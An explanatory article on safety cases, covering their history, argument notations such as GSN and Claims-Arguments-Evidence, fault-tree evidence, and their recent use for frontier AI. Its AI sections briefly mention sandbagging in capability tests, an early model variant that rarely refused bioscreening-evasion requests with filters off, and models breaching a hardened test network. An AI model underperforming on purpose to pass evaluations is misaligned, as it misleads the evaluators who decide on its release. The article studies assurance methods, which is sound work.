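# Safety cases: recording why a system is believed safe, and how regulators and auditors use the record

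## What a safety case is and where it came from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation responsible for the system writes it, normally because someone has to decide whether the system may start running, keep running or be changed. The practice became formal in British nuclear power in the 1960s and reached North Sea oil platforms after a fire killed 167 men in 1988. Engineers now write safety cases for railways, warships and air traffic control, and some developers of advanced AI have included them in their safety policies.

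Many later authors define a safety case in wording borrowed from the UK Ministry of Defence. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a chapter of the Ministry's online manual for people who buy and maintain military equipment, repeats the definition from the Ministry's safety standard. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that has to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for "a given application in a given environment".

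People who write safety cases often neglect the argument. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, described documents with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how separate failures could combine into an accident) and almost no explanation of how they related to the system's safety, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York who had reviewed a number of real cases, concluded that an organisation can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. The opposite fault is an argument without supporting evidence, which gives readers no reason to believe it.

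The application and the environment matter because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong place. In Kelly's example, a house brick is harmless in a garden wall but dangerous on the edge of a scaffold, so nobody can argue that bricks are safe in general. A safety case therefore defines which version of the system it covers, for how long and in what use, and what it leaves out (sabotage, for instance).

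Suppose a man builds a tree house, and a neighbour asks whether it is safe before her children climb up. If he replies, "It's solid, I built it myself", he gives her an assurance without evidence. He could instead hand her a folder containing the timber merchant's invoice, photographs of the bolts, and a note that the platform held 400 kilograms of sandbags overnight. That is evidence, but she has to work out for herself what it proves. A safety case would claim that the tree house is safe for up to four children under twelve, in dry weather, until next spring. It would list the ways a child could get hurt and address each one. For example, four children of that age weigh perhaps 160 kilograms together and the platform held 400, so it should not give way. With the reasoning on paper, the neighbour can see that the sandbag test didn't account for children jumping, and that nothing in the folder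 concerns the railing.

### Reports, risk assessments and certificates

A safety case report summarises a safety case at one moment, usually for a decision-maker or regulator. The case itself includes all the supporting material, which may be kept in several places and keeps changing. Under ASEMS, managers can therefore approve the report, but nobody can approve the body of evidence. A large military project produces a report at each milestone, from the business case through trials and entry into service to disposal. The terms are used more loosely elsewhere, and in British offshore law the "safety case" is the document that the operator sends to the regulator.

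Every safety case centers on a risk assessment, which identifies hazards (states of the system that could lead to harm) and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The case must also show that the assessors used suitable methods, that the people in key roles were competent, and that the system meets absolute legal requirements, which do not allow weighing one risk against another.

A certificate of compliance records that a system meets a published standard. The Ministry's manual treats certificates as one kind of evidence within the safety case. They are seldom enough on their own. A standard's list of requirements expresses somebody else's safety argument, and *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) points out that the reasons behind the requirements are usually missing. An engineer with an unusual system then has no way to tell whether those reasons still apply.

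A safety case may also conclude that a system is not safe enough. ASEMS treats this as a valid result, to be stated clearly along with the shortfalls, and preferably reached before the project has spent too much money.

### Who writes it and who judges it

The duty holder is the organisation legally responsible for the system's safety. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), a notice from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, assigns both the writing and the ownership of a nuclear safety case to the duty holder. In practice contractors often do much of the drafting. The Ministry of Defence allows this but keeps ownership with the project team, and it warns contractors against working alone, since they may know little about how crews will use the equipment. (The Ministry reserves "duty holder" for the person, usually in an operational command, who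 decides whether to accept the risk of using it.)

Reviewers examine a safety case that they did not write. Some work for the duty holder, and others come from outside, such as the independent safety auditors that military projects may appoint. The regulator is the public authority that makes its own judgement and, in many industries, can withhold permission to operate.

None of these outsiders takes over responsibility for safety. The Ministry's manual states that a project keeps its duties even when it follows an adviser's recommendations or a regulator's rules. Barrell (1992), who then ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that only the operators can make safety management work on their own installations.

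### Goal-setting and prescriptive regulation

This division of labour belongs to goal-setting regulation, in which the law states a result and the operator chooses how to reach it and must show that the choice is good enough. Prescriptive regulation instead lists the measures an operator must take, and inspectors check that the operator has taken them. British law commonly sets the goal of reducing risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and the operator uses the safety case to show that it has met that goal.

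Britain's move towards setting safety goals began with Lord Robens's committee on workplace safety, which reported in 1972 that the country had too much safety law and that much of it was irrelevant. In *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, Allison (1995) repeats one of the committee's examples, in which only 19 per cent of 270 accidents on 140 construction sites in 1966 could be attributed to a breach of the law. This suggests that the rules didn't address most of the causes of accidents, though it doesn't show that goals would have worked better.

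Another argument against detailed rules is that they go out of date as equipment changes and can discourage safer designs that the rule-makers never thought of. Operators may also come to care more about compliance than about safety. Kelly added in a 2011 lecture that developers know more about their products than regulators do, so they are the natural people to explain why those products are safe.

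Allison, who had succeeded Barrell at the offshore division, called the change to goal-setting difficult for the regulator as well as for industry. Allison described the inspector's old job as close to ticking a list. Under goal-setting, inspectors have to judge whether an operator's reasoning is thorough and then whether the operator does what the safety case describes.

In practice, safety regimes mix prescriptive and goal-setting rules. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objected to presenting the two as alternatives, and noted that Britain and Australia both kept some prescriptive rules for offshore work. In nuclear power, ONR describes most of its site licence conditions as goal-setting.

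### From Windscale to the North Sea

In October 1957, a reactor at Windscale, which made plutonium for Britain, caught fire. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* credits the fire with the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and the inspectorate that enforced it. The fire contributed to both, but its role is easy to overstate. According to the same magazine's *UKAEA's first 50 years*, officials had already proposed an inspectorate and the fire hastened it. The minister Reginald Maudling did not mention Windscale when he opened the main debate on the licensing Bill (Hansard, 1959).

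The Bill barred anyone from building or running a reactor without a licence, whose conditions could cover everything from design to maintenance. It exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. In 1959, Maudling justified the exemption on the grounds that the Authority's staff knew more about experimental reactors than any inspector could. Kelly would later give the same gap in knowledge as a reason for requiring a safety case.

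*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case in the nuclear industry to 1965. In the early 1970s, the inspectorate halted construction of reactors at Hartlepool because an inspector disliked the boiler design, and the redesign took nearly 18 months. The national electricity utility did not want to face such demands again with a station half built. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this led to the preliminary safety report, a stage of the safety case meant to settle the main questions before construction.

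Chemical plants followed after two major accidents. In 1974 an explosion destroyed the works at Flixborough, in the east of England, and killed 28 workers. Two years later a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive, which Britain implemented through regulations in 1984. Manufacturers now had to write down what dangerous substances they held, what major accidents could happen and what they were doing about them. Barrell distinguished sharply between such a report and a safety case. The 1984 regulations required manufacturers to provide information but not to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate, and the regulator did not have to accept or reject what it received.

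None of this applied to the offshore industry. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, started a fire that grew as gas pipelines ruptured one after another. The disaster killed 167 men. The Loss Prevention Bulletin, a process-safety journal, reports that at least 81 men were sheltering in the accommodation block when it slid into the sea.

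Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, over some of them. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that poor communication and weak management were underlying causes of the disaster, and that the inspection system had not sufficiently examined them. His report came out on 12 November 1990, and the two front benches drew different lessons from it in the Commons that afternoon (Hansard, 1990). The energy secretary, John Wakeham, said Cullen had not questioned how well the inspections worked in their own terms. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, quoted Cullen's finding that the inspectors were "inadequately trained, guided and led", and asked whether the department really had eight field inspectors for 217 installations. If Dobson's reading is fair, nobody had enforced the rules properly,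 so Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against prescriptive rules than its place in this history implies.

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The central one was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation, covering the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge and escape. In November 1992, ministers made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992), which took effect on 31 May 1993. One regulation legally requires operators to do what their own safety case says. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that running an installation without an accepted case became unlawful after 30 November 1995. By then HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations and refused none, though Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe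 U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that many operators first had to commit to major improvements.

### Defence, rail and frontier AI

By 2003, according to Kelly, safety cases were established in defence, aerospace and railways, with examples covering the Eurofighter's avionics, submarine propulsion and an extension of the London Underground. Accidents such as Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail disaster had driven much of their adoption. In Kelly's view, the companies involved had known about safety and had standards to follow, but had failed to show that anyone had thought through the dangers systematically.

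The Ministry of Defence also had reason to keep a written record because its staff change posts often. ASEMS recommends written safety cases partly because people in a large organisation otherwise forget why a decision was made. A written safety case can still be inadequate, as the Ministry learned from the Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case missed obvious risks, according to *Zen and safety cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

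Feakins and colleagues trace how safety cases later spread to health care, high-rise buildings and cars that rely on machine learning, and then, starting in 2024, to frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Which models count changes over time, because the usual test is whether a model can "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day.

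Research papers, rather than a public inquiry, brought safety cases to frontier AI. Two notable ones appeared in 2024, one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and the other by Marie Buhl and colleagues. Both groups argue that the method is worth trying for AI because it has worked for reactors and aircraft. Also in 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, added safety cases to its programme. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks.

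Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, doubt that the inference currently holds. It depends on AI developers adopting the methods as well as the name, and they think much of the AI work starts too late, assessing whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is fit to fly because of choices its engineers made and recorded from the first design onwards, and the tests before release are one step among many. Clymer and colleagues had recognised part of this problem. They wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training a model, but their paper covers only deployment.

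## How the argument is structured

The argument in a safety case connects a general claim, such as "this pump is safe", to the test reports and analyses that support it. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, with the general claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the requirement for such an argument to the 1970s and the diagrams to the 1990s.

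### Toulmin's model

In the 1950s, the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a model of how people justify a claim. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists its six elements. The claim might be that an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a controlled rate, will deliver the right dose. The data, or grounds, are the facts that support the claim, such as 1,000 correct test doses. The warrant is the reason those facts support the claim, in this case that pumps which pass the test also work properly on patients. Backing is support for the warrant, such as service records from earlier models. A qualifier, such as "almost certainly", gives the strength of the claim. A rebuttal is an exception to the claim, such as a low battery, which the tests did not cover.

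The warrant was the most important idea safety engineers took from Toulmin. The unexplained fault trees that Kelly complained about were data without a warrant. Engineers also used the conclusion of one argument as data for the next, building small arguments into a tree.

Safety engineers were slower to adopt rebuttals than other parts of Toulmin's model of argument. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, acknowledges Toulmin's heavy influence on the notation it defines. The notation dates from the early 1990s, but the standard did not provide for objections until this third version.

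### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came from the University of York and is, according to Hawkins, the most common notation for safety arguments. It has six main elements, each with its own shape:

- A goal (rectangle) is a claim, written as a sentence that could be true or false.
- A strategy (parallelogram) explains how a goal follows from the goals beneath it, much like Toulmin's warrant.
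- A solution (circle) is a reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context (rounded box) defines a term or limits the scope of a claim.
- An assumption (oval marked "A") is a statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported.
- A justification (oval marked "J") gives the authors' reason for choosing a goal or strategy.

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to contexts, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a branch that the authors have not yet developed. The arrows must never form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

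A context or assumption applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to, while a justification applies only to that element. Overlooking a context can make an argument fail. In an example from SCSC, the top goal requires a property to hold seven days a week, but the supporting argument covers only Monday to Friday, so it fails however good the weekday evidence is.

### An infusion pump, from top claim to evidence

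Hawkins illustrates GSN with a pump that delivers insulin, which lowers blood sugar. The top goal, the definitions and the three hazards below come from that example. The lower branches are invented, because Hawkins does not continue the argument from the hazards down to evidence. The hazard log is the engineers' running list of hazards, and "ALARP" means "as low as reasonably practicable".

- Goal: The infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
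  - Context: "Infusion pump" means the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers.
  - Context: "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is ALARP.
  - Context: "Routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, for conditions in the treatment guidelines.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard in the hazard log.
    - Context: The current hazard log for this pump.
    - Assumption: The log contains every credible hazard.
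    - Goal: The risk of dangerously low blood sugar is ALARP.
      - Strategy: Argue over each way the pump could deliver an overdose.
        - Assumption: The only ways are a software error, a motor that fails to stop, and a mistyped dose.
        - Assumption: The doctor prescribed the right dose.
        - Goal: The software never commands more insulin than the user entered.
          - Solution: Report of the dose-calculation tests.
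        - Goal: If the motor fails to stop, a separate cut-off stops it before the extra insulin can cause harm.
          - Solution: Report of tests in which engineers forced the motor to keep running.
        - Goal: The pump refuses any dose above the patient's safe maximum.
          - Assumption: The clinic entered the right maximum.
          - Solution: Report of a trial in which users typed wrong doses.
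    - Goal: The risk of dangerously high blood sugar is ALARP.
      - Assumption: Someone responds to the alarm.
      - Goal: If the tube blocks, an alarm sounds before blood sugar rises dangerously.
        - Solution: Report of the blocked-tube tests.
    - Goal: The risk of infection is ALARP.
      - Goal: Every part that touches the patient is sterile on delivery.
        - Solution: Sterilisation test records.

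A reader can redraw the tree by giving each line its shape and connecting it to the line it sits under. A real case would need many more branches. For example, a flat battery could also cause high blood sugar.

Hawkins builds the tree from the top down, using a six-step method from Kelly's doctoral thesis. The writer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, defines the strategy's terms, writes the sub-claims, and repeats until evidence can support each claim directly. Hawkins adds a search after every level for reasons the argument might be wrong. In the pump example, the factory might not build the pump as the design document describes, users might modify it or use it in ways the guide does not cover, and the hazard log might be incomplete. These doubts all concern the contexts, which a hurried reader might take for mere definitions.

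### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the British consultancy Adelard developed. It has only three basic elements, according to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. A claim is a statement that readers can judge true or false, an argument describes the approach to supporting the claim, and evidence is a reference to material such as a reliability analysis. Writers may leave out the argument where the approach is obvious to the intended readers.

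Converting the pump tree to CAE mostly means renaming its parts. Goals become claims, strategies become arguments and solutions become evidence. The definitions move into the text that accompanies each claim. The arrows reverse and run from the evidence up towards the top claim.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, found a larger difference in how people use the two notations. ("Assurance case" is the broader term for a safety case or a similar argument about another property, such as security.) CAE users put more effort into explaining each step, sometimes at length, while GSN users rely more on the diagram to convey the argument. Rushby also criticised both notations for leaving the exact meaning of some elements undefined. A diagram in either notation records what its authors assert, so it can follow all the drawing rules and still present a bad argument.

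### Five building blocks and the side-claim

Neither notation restricts what kind of reasoning may go into a step. To narrow the choice, Bloomfield and Netkachova analysed real cases and derived a small set of standard steps, or building blocks, in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (2014). Bloomfield and Rushby later made five such blocks the basis of Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging safety cases and similar arguments.

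Each block normally has a side-claim, which states what must be true for the step to work. The definitions below follow *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), and the pump examples are again invented.

| Block | What it does | Pump example | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a claim more precise | "The pump does not overdose" becomes "the pump never delivers more than one unit above the set dose" | One extra unit would not harm any patient who uses the pump |
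| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | "The pumps on sale do not overdose" becomes "the prototype does not overdose" | The factory builds the pumps exactly like the prototype |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | "Every hazard is under control" becomes one claim for each hazard | The list of hazards is complete |
| Calculation | Works out a value in the claim | The motor fails to stop once in 1,000 years of use, and the cut-off fails one time in 1,000, so both fail together about once in a million years | The two failures are independent |
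| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to evidence | "No test dose exceeded the limit" rests on the test report | The engineers tested the same software version that patients will use |

Writing down the side-claims shows reviewers what to challenge. If small children will use the pump, one extra unit of insulin may well be dangerous, and the concretion fails. The calculation fails if a single electrical fault can both keep the motor running and disable the cut-off, because the two failures would then happen together far more often than once in a million years.

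In a typical Assurance 2.0 case, concretion comes near the top, because the first claim is usually vague. Substitutions then lead from general descriptions of the system to its actual parts, and evidence comes at the bottom. Decomposition and calculation can appear anywhere.

Dividing a claim by hazard is the most familiar of these steps. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires the side-claim for this step to establish that the engineers have identified all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. Evidence that the engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis might support the side-claim. Alternatively, it can remain an open assumption, as in the pump tree.

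In Hawkins's example, this side-claim is false because the hazard log does not mention allergies, although some patients are known from earlier infusion pumps to react allergically to the materials. The pump could harm someone even if the claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection were all true and supported by excellent evidence. Hawkins adds the allergy to the log and a fourth claim to the tree.

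In logical terms, a side-claim is simply one more premise. Write S for "the list of hazards is complete", H₁, H₂ and H₃ for the claims about the three hazards, and P for "the pump is adequately safe". The authors want to argue that if S is true, then H₁, H₂ and H₃ together imply P:

S → ((H₁ ∧ H₂ ∧ H₃) → P)

This is equivalent to saying that all four premises together imply P:

(S ∧ H₁ ∧ H₂ ∧ H₃) → P

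Bloomfield and Rushby keep the side-claim separate only because it serves a different purpose and reviewers should give it particular attention. Published outlines often omit side-claims to save space. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* does so too, with a warning that a real case would have to state and justify them.

### Must every step be deductive?

In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An inductive argument makes its conclusion only probable or credible. For example, if the cut-off stopped the motor in all 500 tests, it will probably do so next time. Safety cases usually mix the two, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

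Bloomfield and Rushby want induction used only at the bottom of the tree, where evidence supports a claim, and want every step from sub-claims to a higher claim to be deductive. They reason that if the sub-claims merely "strongly suggest" the claim above them, either the step is a fallacy or a sub-claim is missing.

Rushby (2017) argues in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that when the premises of a step suggest its conclusion without implying it, some further premise should close the gap. If nobody can imagine one, the step must be wrong altogether. If the people writing the case know anything about the missing premise, it would be irresponsible to leave it out. If they know nothing about it, they cannot say how much doubt it brings into the case.

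The overdose branch of the pump tree has a gap of this kind. The software, the cut-off and the dose limit could all work as claimed without the risk being ALARP, because the engineers might have left out another cheap safeguard. The missing premise is that no further reasonable safeguard exists. A reviewer could easily miss this by asking only whether the three claims support the goal, but would find it by asking whether they guarantee the goal.

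Rushby's other main argument is that nobody can keep a large safety case in mind all at once, so reviewers need to check it piece by piece. If the steps are deductive, they can do this by checking whether each step's sub-claims imply its claim. When a step has an admitted gap, a reviewer has to decide whether the gap matters. If it doesn't, the step could have been called deductive. If something elsewhere in the case is supposed to fill the gap, the reviewer has to find it.

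Rushby had earlier called Toulmin's influence on the field "unfortunate" for the same reason. In classical logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter. Rushby added that there was no generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments.

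Hawkins takes the opposite view, that safety arguments are mostly inductive because nobody can prove a system safe with certainty. Dividing the argument by hazard is one example, since engineers can never be sure they have identified every hazard. Rushby makes this step deductive by adding the premise that the listed hazards are the only ones. This "is not a trick", Rushby argues, because reviewers will then concentrate on the evidence for that premise, such as the method of hazard analysis and its past record.

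Writing the premise down does not make it more certain. Rushby concedes that all safety cases are inductive in the strict sense, because their authors are not omniscient. Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach "natural language deductivism", a label that began as a criticism. They require premises to be plausible rather than certain. So neither side would claim to know that the pump's hazard log is complete.

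Hawkins and Rushby disagree about where to record doubts. Hawkins would put them in a separate "confidence argument", which covers how rigorously the engineers searched for hazards, how experienced they were and who reviewed the log. That keeps the main argument short and focused on the ways the pump could hurt someone. Rushby considers the separation a mistake that comes from tolerating inductive steps. Such steps have no clear standard of adequacy, so authors keep adding reassuring material.

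The pump example doesn't settle whether each step in the argument should be deductive. A reviewer who required a deductive step would have asked whether the hazard log was complete, but Hawkins asked the same question while treating the argument as inductive. Rushby's rule has the advantage of requiring reviewers to ask about completeness at every step, even when nobody has thought of a particular objection.

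The case for induction is stronger when the system is an AI model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, so they cannot derive a complete list of dangers from the design. Developers also often have no known right answers to test against, and can then argue only that the model is no worse than an existing system. Lee and colleagues would use deduction for a system's architecture and controls, and induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation) for test results. A developer could still make the step deductive by adding the premise "these are all the dangerous things the model can do", but would struggle to find good evidence for that premise.

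Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that steps should be deductive has exceptions. In 2020 they asked for steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and suggested marking unfinished steps with a side-claim that reads "something missing here". Their 2024 paper, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, lets authors keep an inductive step if they label it and treat it with special care. That paper deals mainly with conventional systems, such as flight controls, whose developers understand almost completely how they work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, accepts inductive steps as part of a sound case as long as each one reaches a probability or credibility level fixed beforehand.

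## How risk analyses and test reports become evidence

Every branch of a safety argument ends in a document, such as the report of the dose-calculation tests at the bottom of the pump tree. Engineers call these documents artefacts, and many are written for other reasons, such as helping a designer find weak points. An artefact becomes evidence when someone uses it to support a claim, and each kind of artefact supports some claims better than others.

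### What each artefact can show

A hazard log lists the known hazards, the measures against each, the person responsible and whether the work is finished. It can show that the engineers dealt with every hazard they identified, but not that they identified every hazard. The pump's log, for example, had no entry for allergies. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to keep hazard logs because they already publish evaluations and system cards (reports on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards).

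To find hazards, engineers can hold a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that came from the chemical industry in the 1960s. A small team goes through the design one part at a time and applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late", to what should happen there. For the pump, "more flow" means an overdose and "reverse flow" means blood entering the tube. The minutes record which deviations the team considered and what it decided about them, but not how likely each deviation is. If the team worked from an out-of-date drawing, the study covers a different design from the pump being built.

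In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure, so the analysis is well suited to supporting a claim that no single failure is dangerous. Because it usually considers one failure at a time, it tends to miss harmful combinations. It can also miss accidents in which every component works as designed, as when a nurse silences an alarm and forgets to turn it back on.

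A fault tree works in the opposite direction, with analysts starting from one unwanted event and working back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If they know how often each part fails, they can calculate how often to expect the event, but the tree covers only that event and the causes they thought of. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a proposal for using language models in safety work on medical devices, advises against assuming that one method fits every case.

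A test report shows what one version of the system did under stated conditions. It is weak evidence about other conditions, and testing alone cannot rule out the very rare failures that matter most in aircraft and reactors. Field data, such as repair records and complaints, cover conditions that nobody thought to test, but they are often incomplete because users don't report every incident, and they may come from an older version of the system. An audit record can show that people followed a procedure, for example that a trained technician sterilised the tubing, but the procedure itself may still be wrong.

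### A small fault tree

Suppose, as before, that the pump's motor fails to stop once in 1,000 years of use, and that the separate cut-off fails one time in 1,000. A fault tree could break these invented figures down further:

- Unwanted event: the motor runs on and the patient gets an overdose. Both of the failures below must happen: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per year.
  - The motor fails to stop. Either cause is enough: 0.0006 + 0.0004 = 0.001 per year.
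    - The motor's switch sticks: 0.0006 per year.
    - The control chip freezes with the motor on: 0.0004 per year.
  - The cut-off fails when the patient needs it. Either cause is enough: 0.0007 + 0.0003 = 0.001.
    - The flow sensor misses the extra insulin: 0.0007.
    - The cut-off's own switch sticks: 0.0003.

When either cause is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities. This slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases in which both happen, but the difference is negligible for rare failures. When both failures must happen, the analyst multiplies. The result is one overdose in a million years of use, or one every ten years among 100,000 patients.

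The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Now suppose that the motor's controls and the cut-off share a circuit board. Damp on the board causes 5 per cent of the motor failures and always disables the cut-off as well. In the other 95 per cent, the cut-off still fails one time in 1,000. The chance that it fails when the motor runs on is now:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

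Multiplying by the motor's failure rate of 0.001 gives 0.000051 overdoses per year of use, or about five a year among 100,000 patients. This is about 51 times the first answer. If the cut-off's own parts failed ten times less often, the overdose rate would fall by less than 2 per cent, because damp would still make it fail. The manufacturer would do better to put the cut-off on a separate, sealed board.

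Testing each part on a dry bench would not reveal the problem. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI systems, which treats two safeguards as possibly linked until a test with both impaired shows otherwise. For example, two filters built on the same AI model might miss the same disguised request. Nobody has yet tested the method in practice.

### From "something measured" to "something useful"

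Bloomfield and Rushby separate two claims that people often treat as one when they cite a test report. The first, about "something measured", states what the evidence is. For the pump, it might be that engineers ran 2,000 dose calculations on version 4.2 of the software and no result exceeded the dose entered. The second, about "something useful", states what the evidence means, in this case that the software never commands more insulin than the user entered.

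Accepting the first claim requires little more than a complete and honest report, but accepting the second requires a reason to think that the 2,000 calculations represent what users will enter, including misplaced decimal points and doses they change halfway through. The same gap exists for other artefacts. The minutes of a requirements review show that the review took place, but someone still has to argue that the requirements are correct. Bloomfield and Rushby also count only a whole test campaign as evidence, which makes it harder to select only the tests that went well.

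An example from the Second World War shows how the second step can go wrong. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and it had data on the bullet holes in planes returning from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines had 1.11, so the fuselage seemed to need the armour more. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that these accurate figures supported armouring the engines instead, because they covered only planes that had survived. Planes could evidently fly home with a damaged fuselage, but those with badly damaged engines had not come back. Complaints about an insulin pump could mislead in a similar way, since they come mostly from patients who are well enough to complain.

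### What an auditor needs

An auditor may have to retrace both steps years later, after the engineers have left. For the dose-calculation tests, the record should include:

- the exact software version, pump model and settings, so that the auditor can compare them with what patients use
- the method, including the equipment and the pass mark, which the engineers should have fixed before testing
- the names of the people who ran the tests and checked the results
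- the dates of the tests
- the raw results, including failed and abandoned runs
- the claim that the report supports, and the reason it supports it

Identifying what was tested takes some care with an AI model, because developers surround the model with filters and other safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model, which differed only in their safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards refused throughout, so a record that gave only the model's name would not show which variant produced which result.

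Links between claims and documents are another weak point, because safety engineers have traditionally cited documents by name and left reviewers to find and check each one. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes prototype software that stores each document's location and format, along with rules for checking it. In a case study of an autonomous underwater vehicle, the software checked the documents behind a claim and identified which claims were affected when a document changed.

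### A template for cyber risk from AI

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out how test results could support the claim that an AI model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They offered the template as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims might turn out to be false. The template uses an inability argument, which is an argument that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. They chose this kind because it was the simplest and because developers at the time largely relied on it.

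The argument begins with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this risk into the risk from conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and the risk from novel attacks, which would use unknown ones.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spare, who looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as the water supply. The danger is that the AI model makes this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years' professional experience. The developer has to test at least the easiest attacks that would cause unacceptable harm, because an AI model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones.

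Developers can't let a model attack a real waterworks, so they test it on proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. These are easy to score because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search.

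Suppose the model scores below the apprentice level. For this score to support the claim that the model cannot turn a non-expert into the equivalent of an apprentice, the exercises must resemble real attacks, the pass mark must be right, and the testers must have got the best performance out of the model. For the most demanding risk models, the testers should give the model tools such as a web browser, train it further on relevant data and keep refining their prompts until the gains level off. They should also consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming, although Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

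The template lists reasons to doubt these claims. Commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks that the model does badly on. A hostile state might train the model on a secret collection of software flaws and get better performance from it than the testers did.

Novel attacks are harder to address because nobody knows what to test. The template supports this part of the argument with evidence that the developer monitors new threats, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can quickly take the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that this evidence is attached directly to the claim, with no argument for why it is enough. Claims-Arguments-Evidence allows writers to omit an obvious argument, but this one is not obvious. The evidence suggests that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond, but it supports the claim about risk only if the response comes before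 serious harm. Even according to the template, the response might come too late, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

### How cyber evaluations have changed

The template's main argument no longer works for some of the most capable models. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

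Evaluators have also moved from short exercises to whole simulated networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right condition for judging an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. Given these results, no developer could credibly make that argument for either Astra model.

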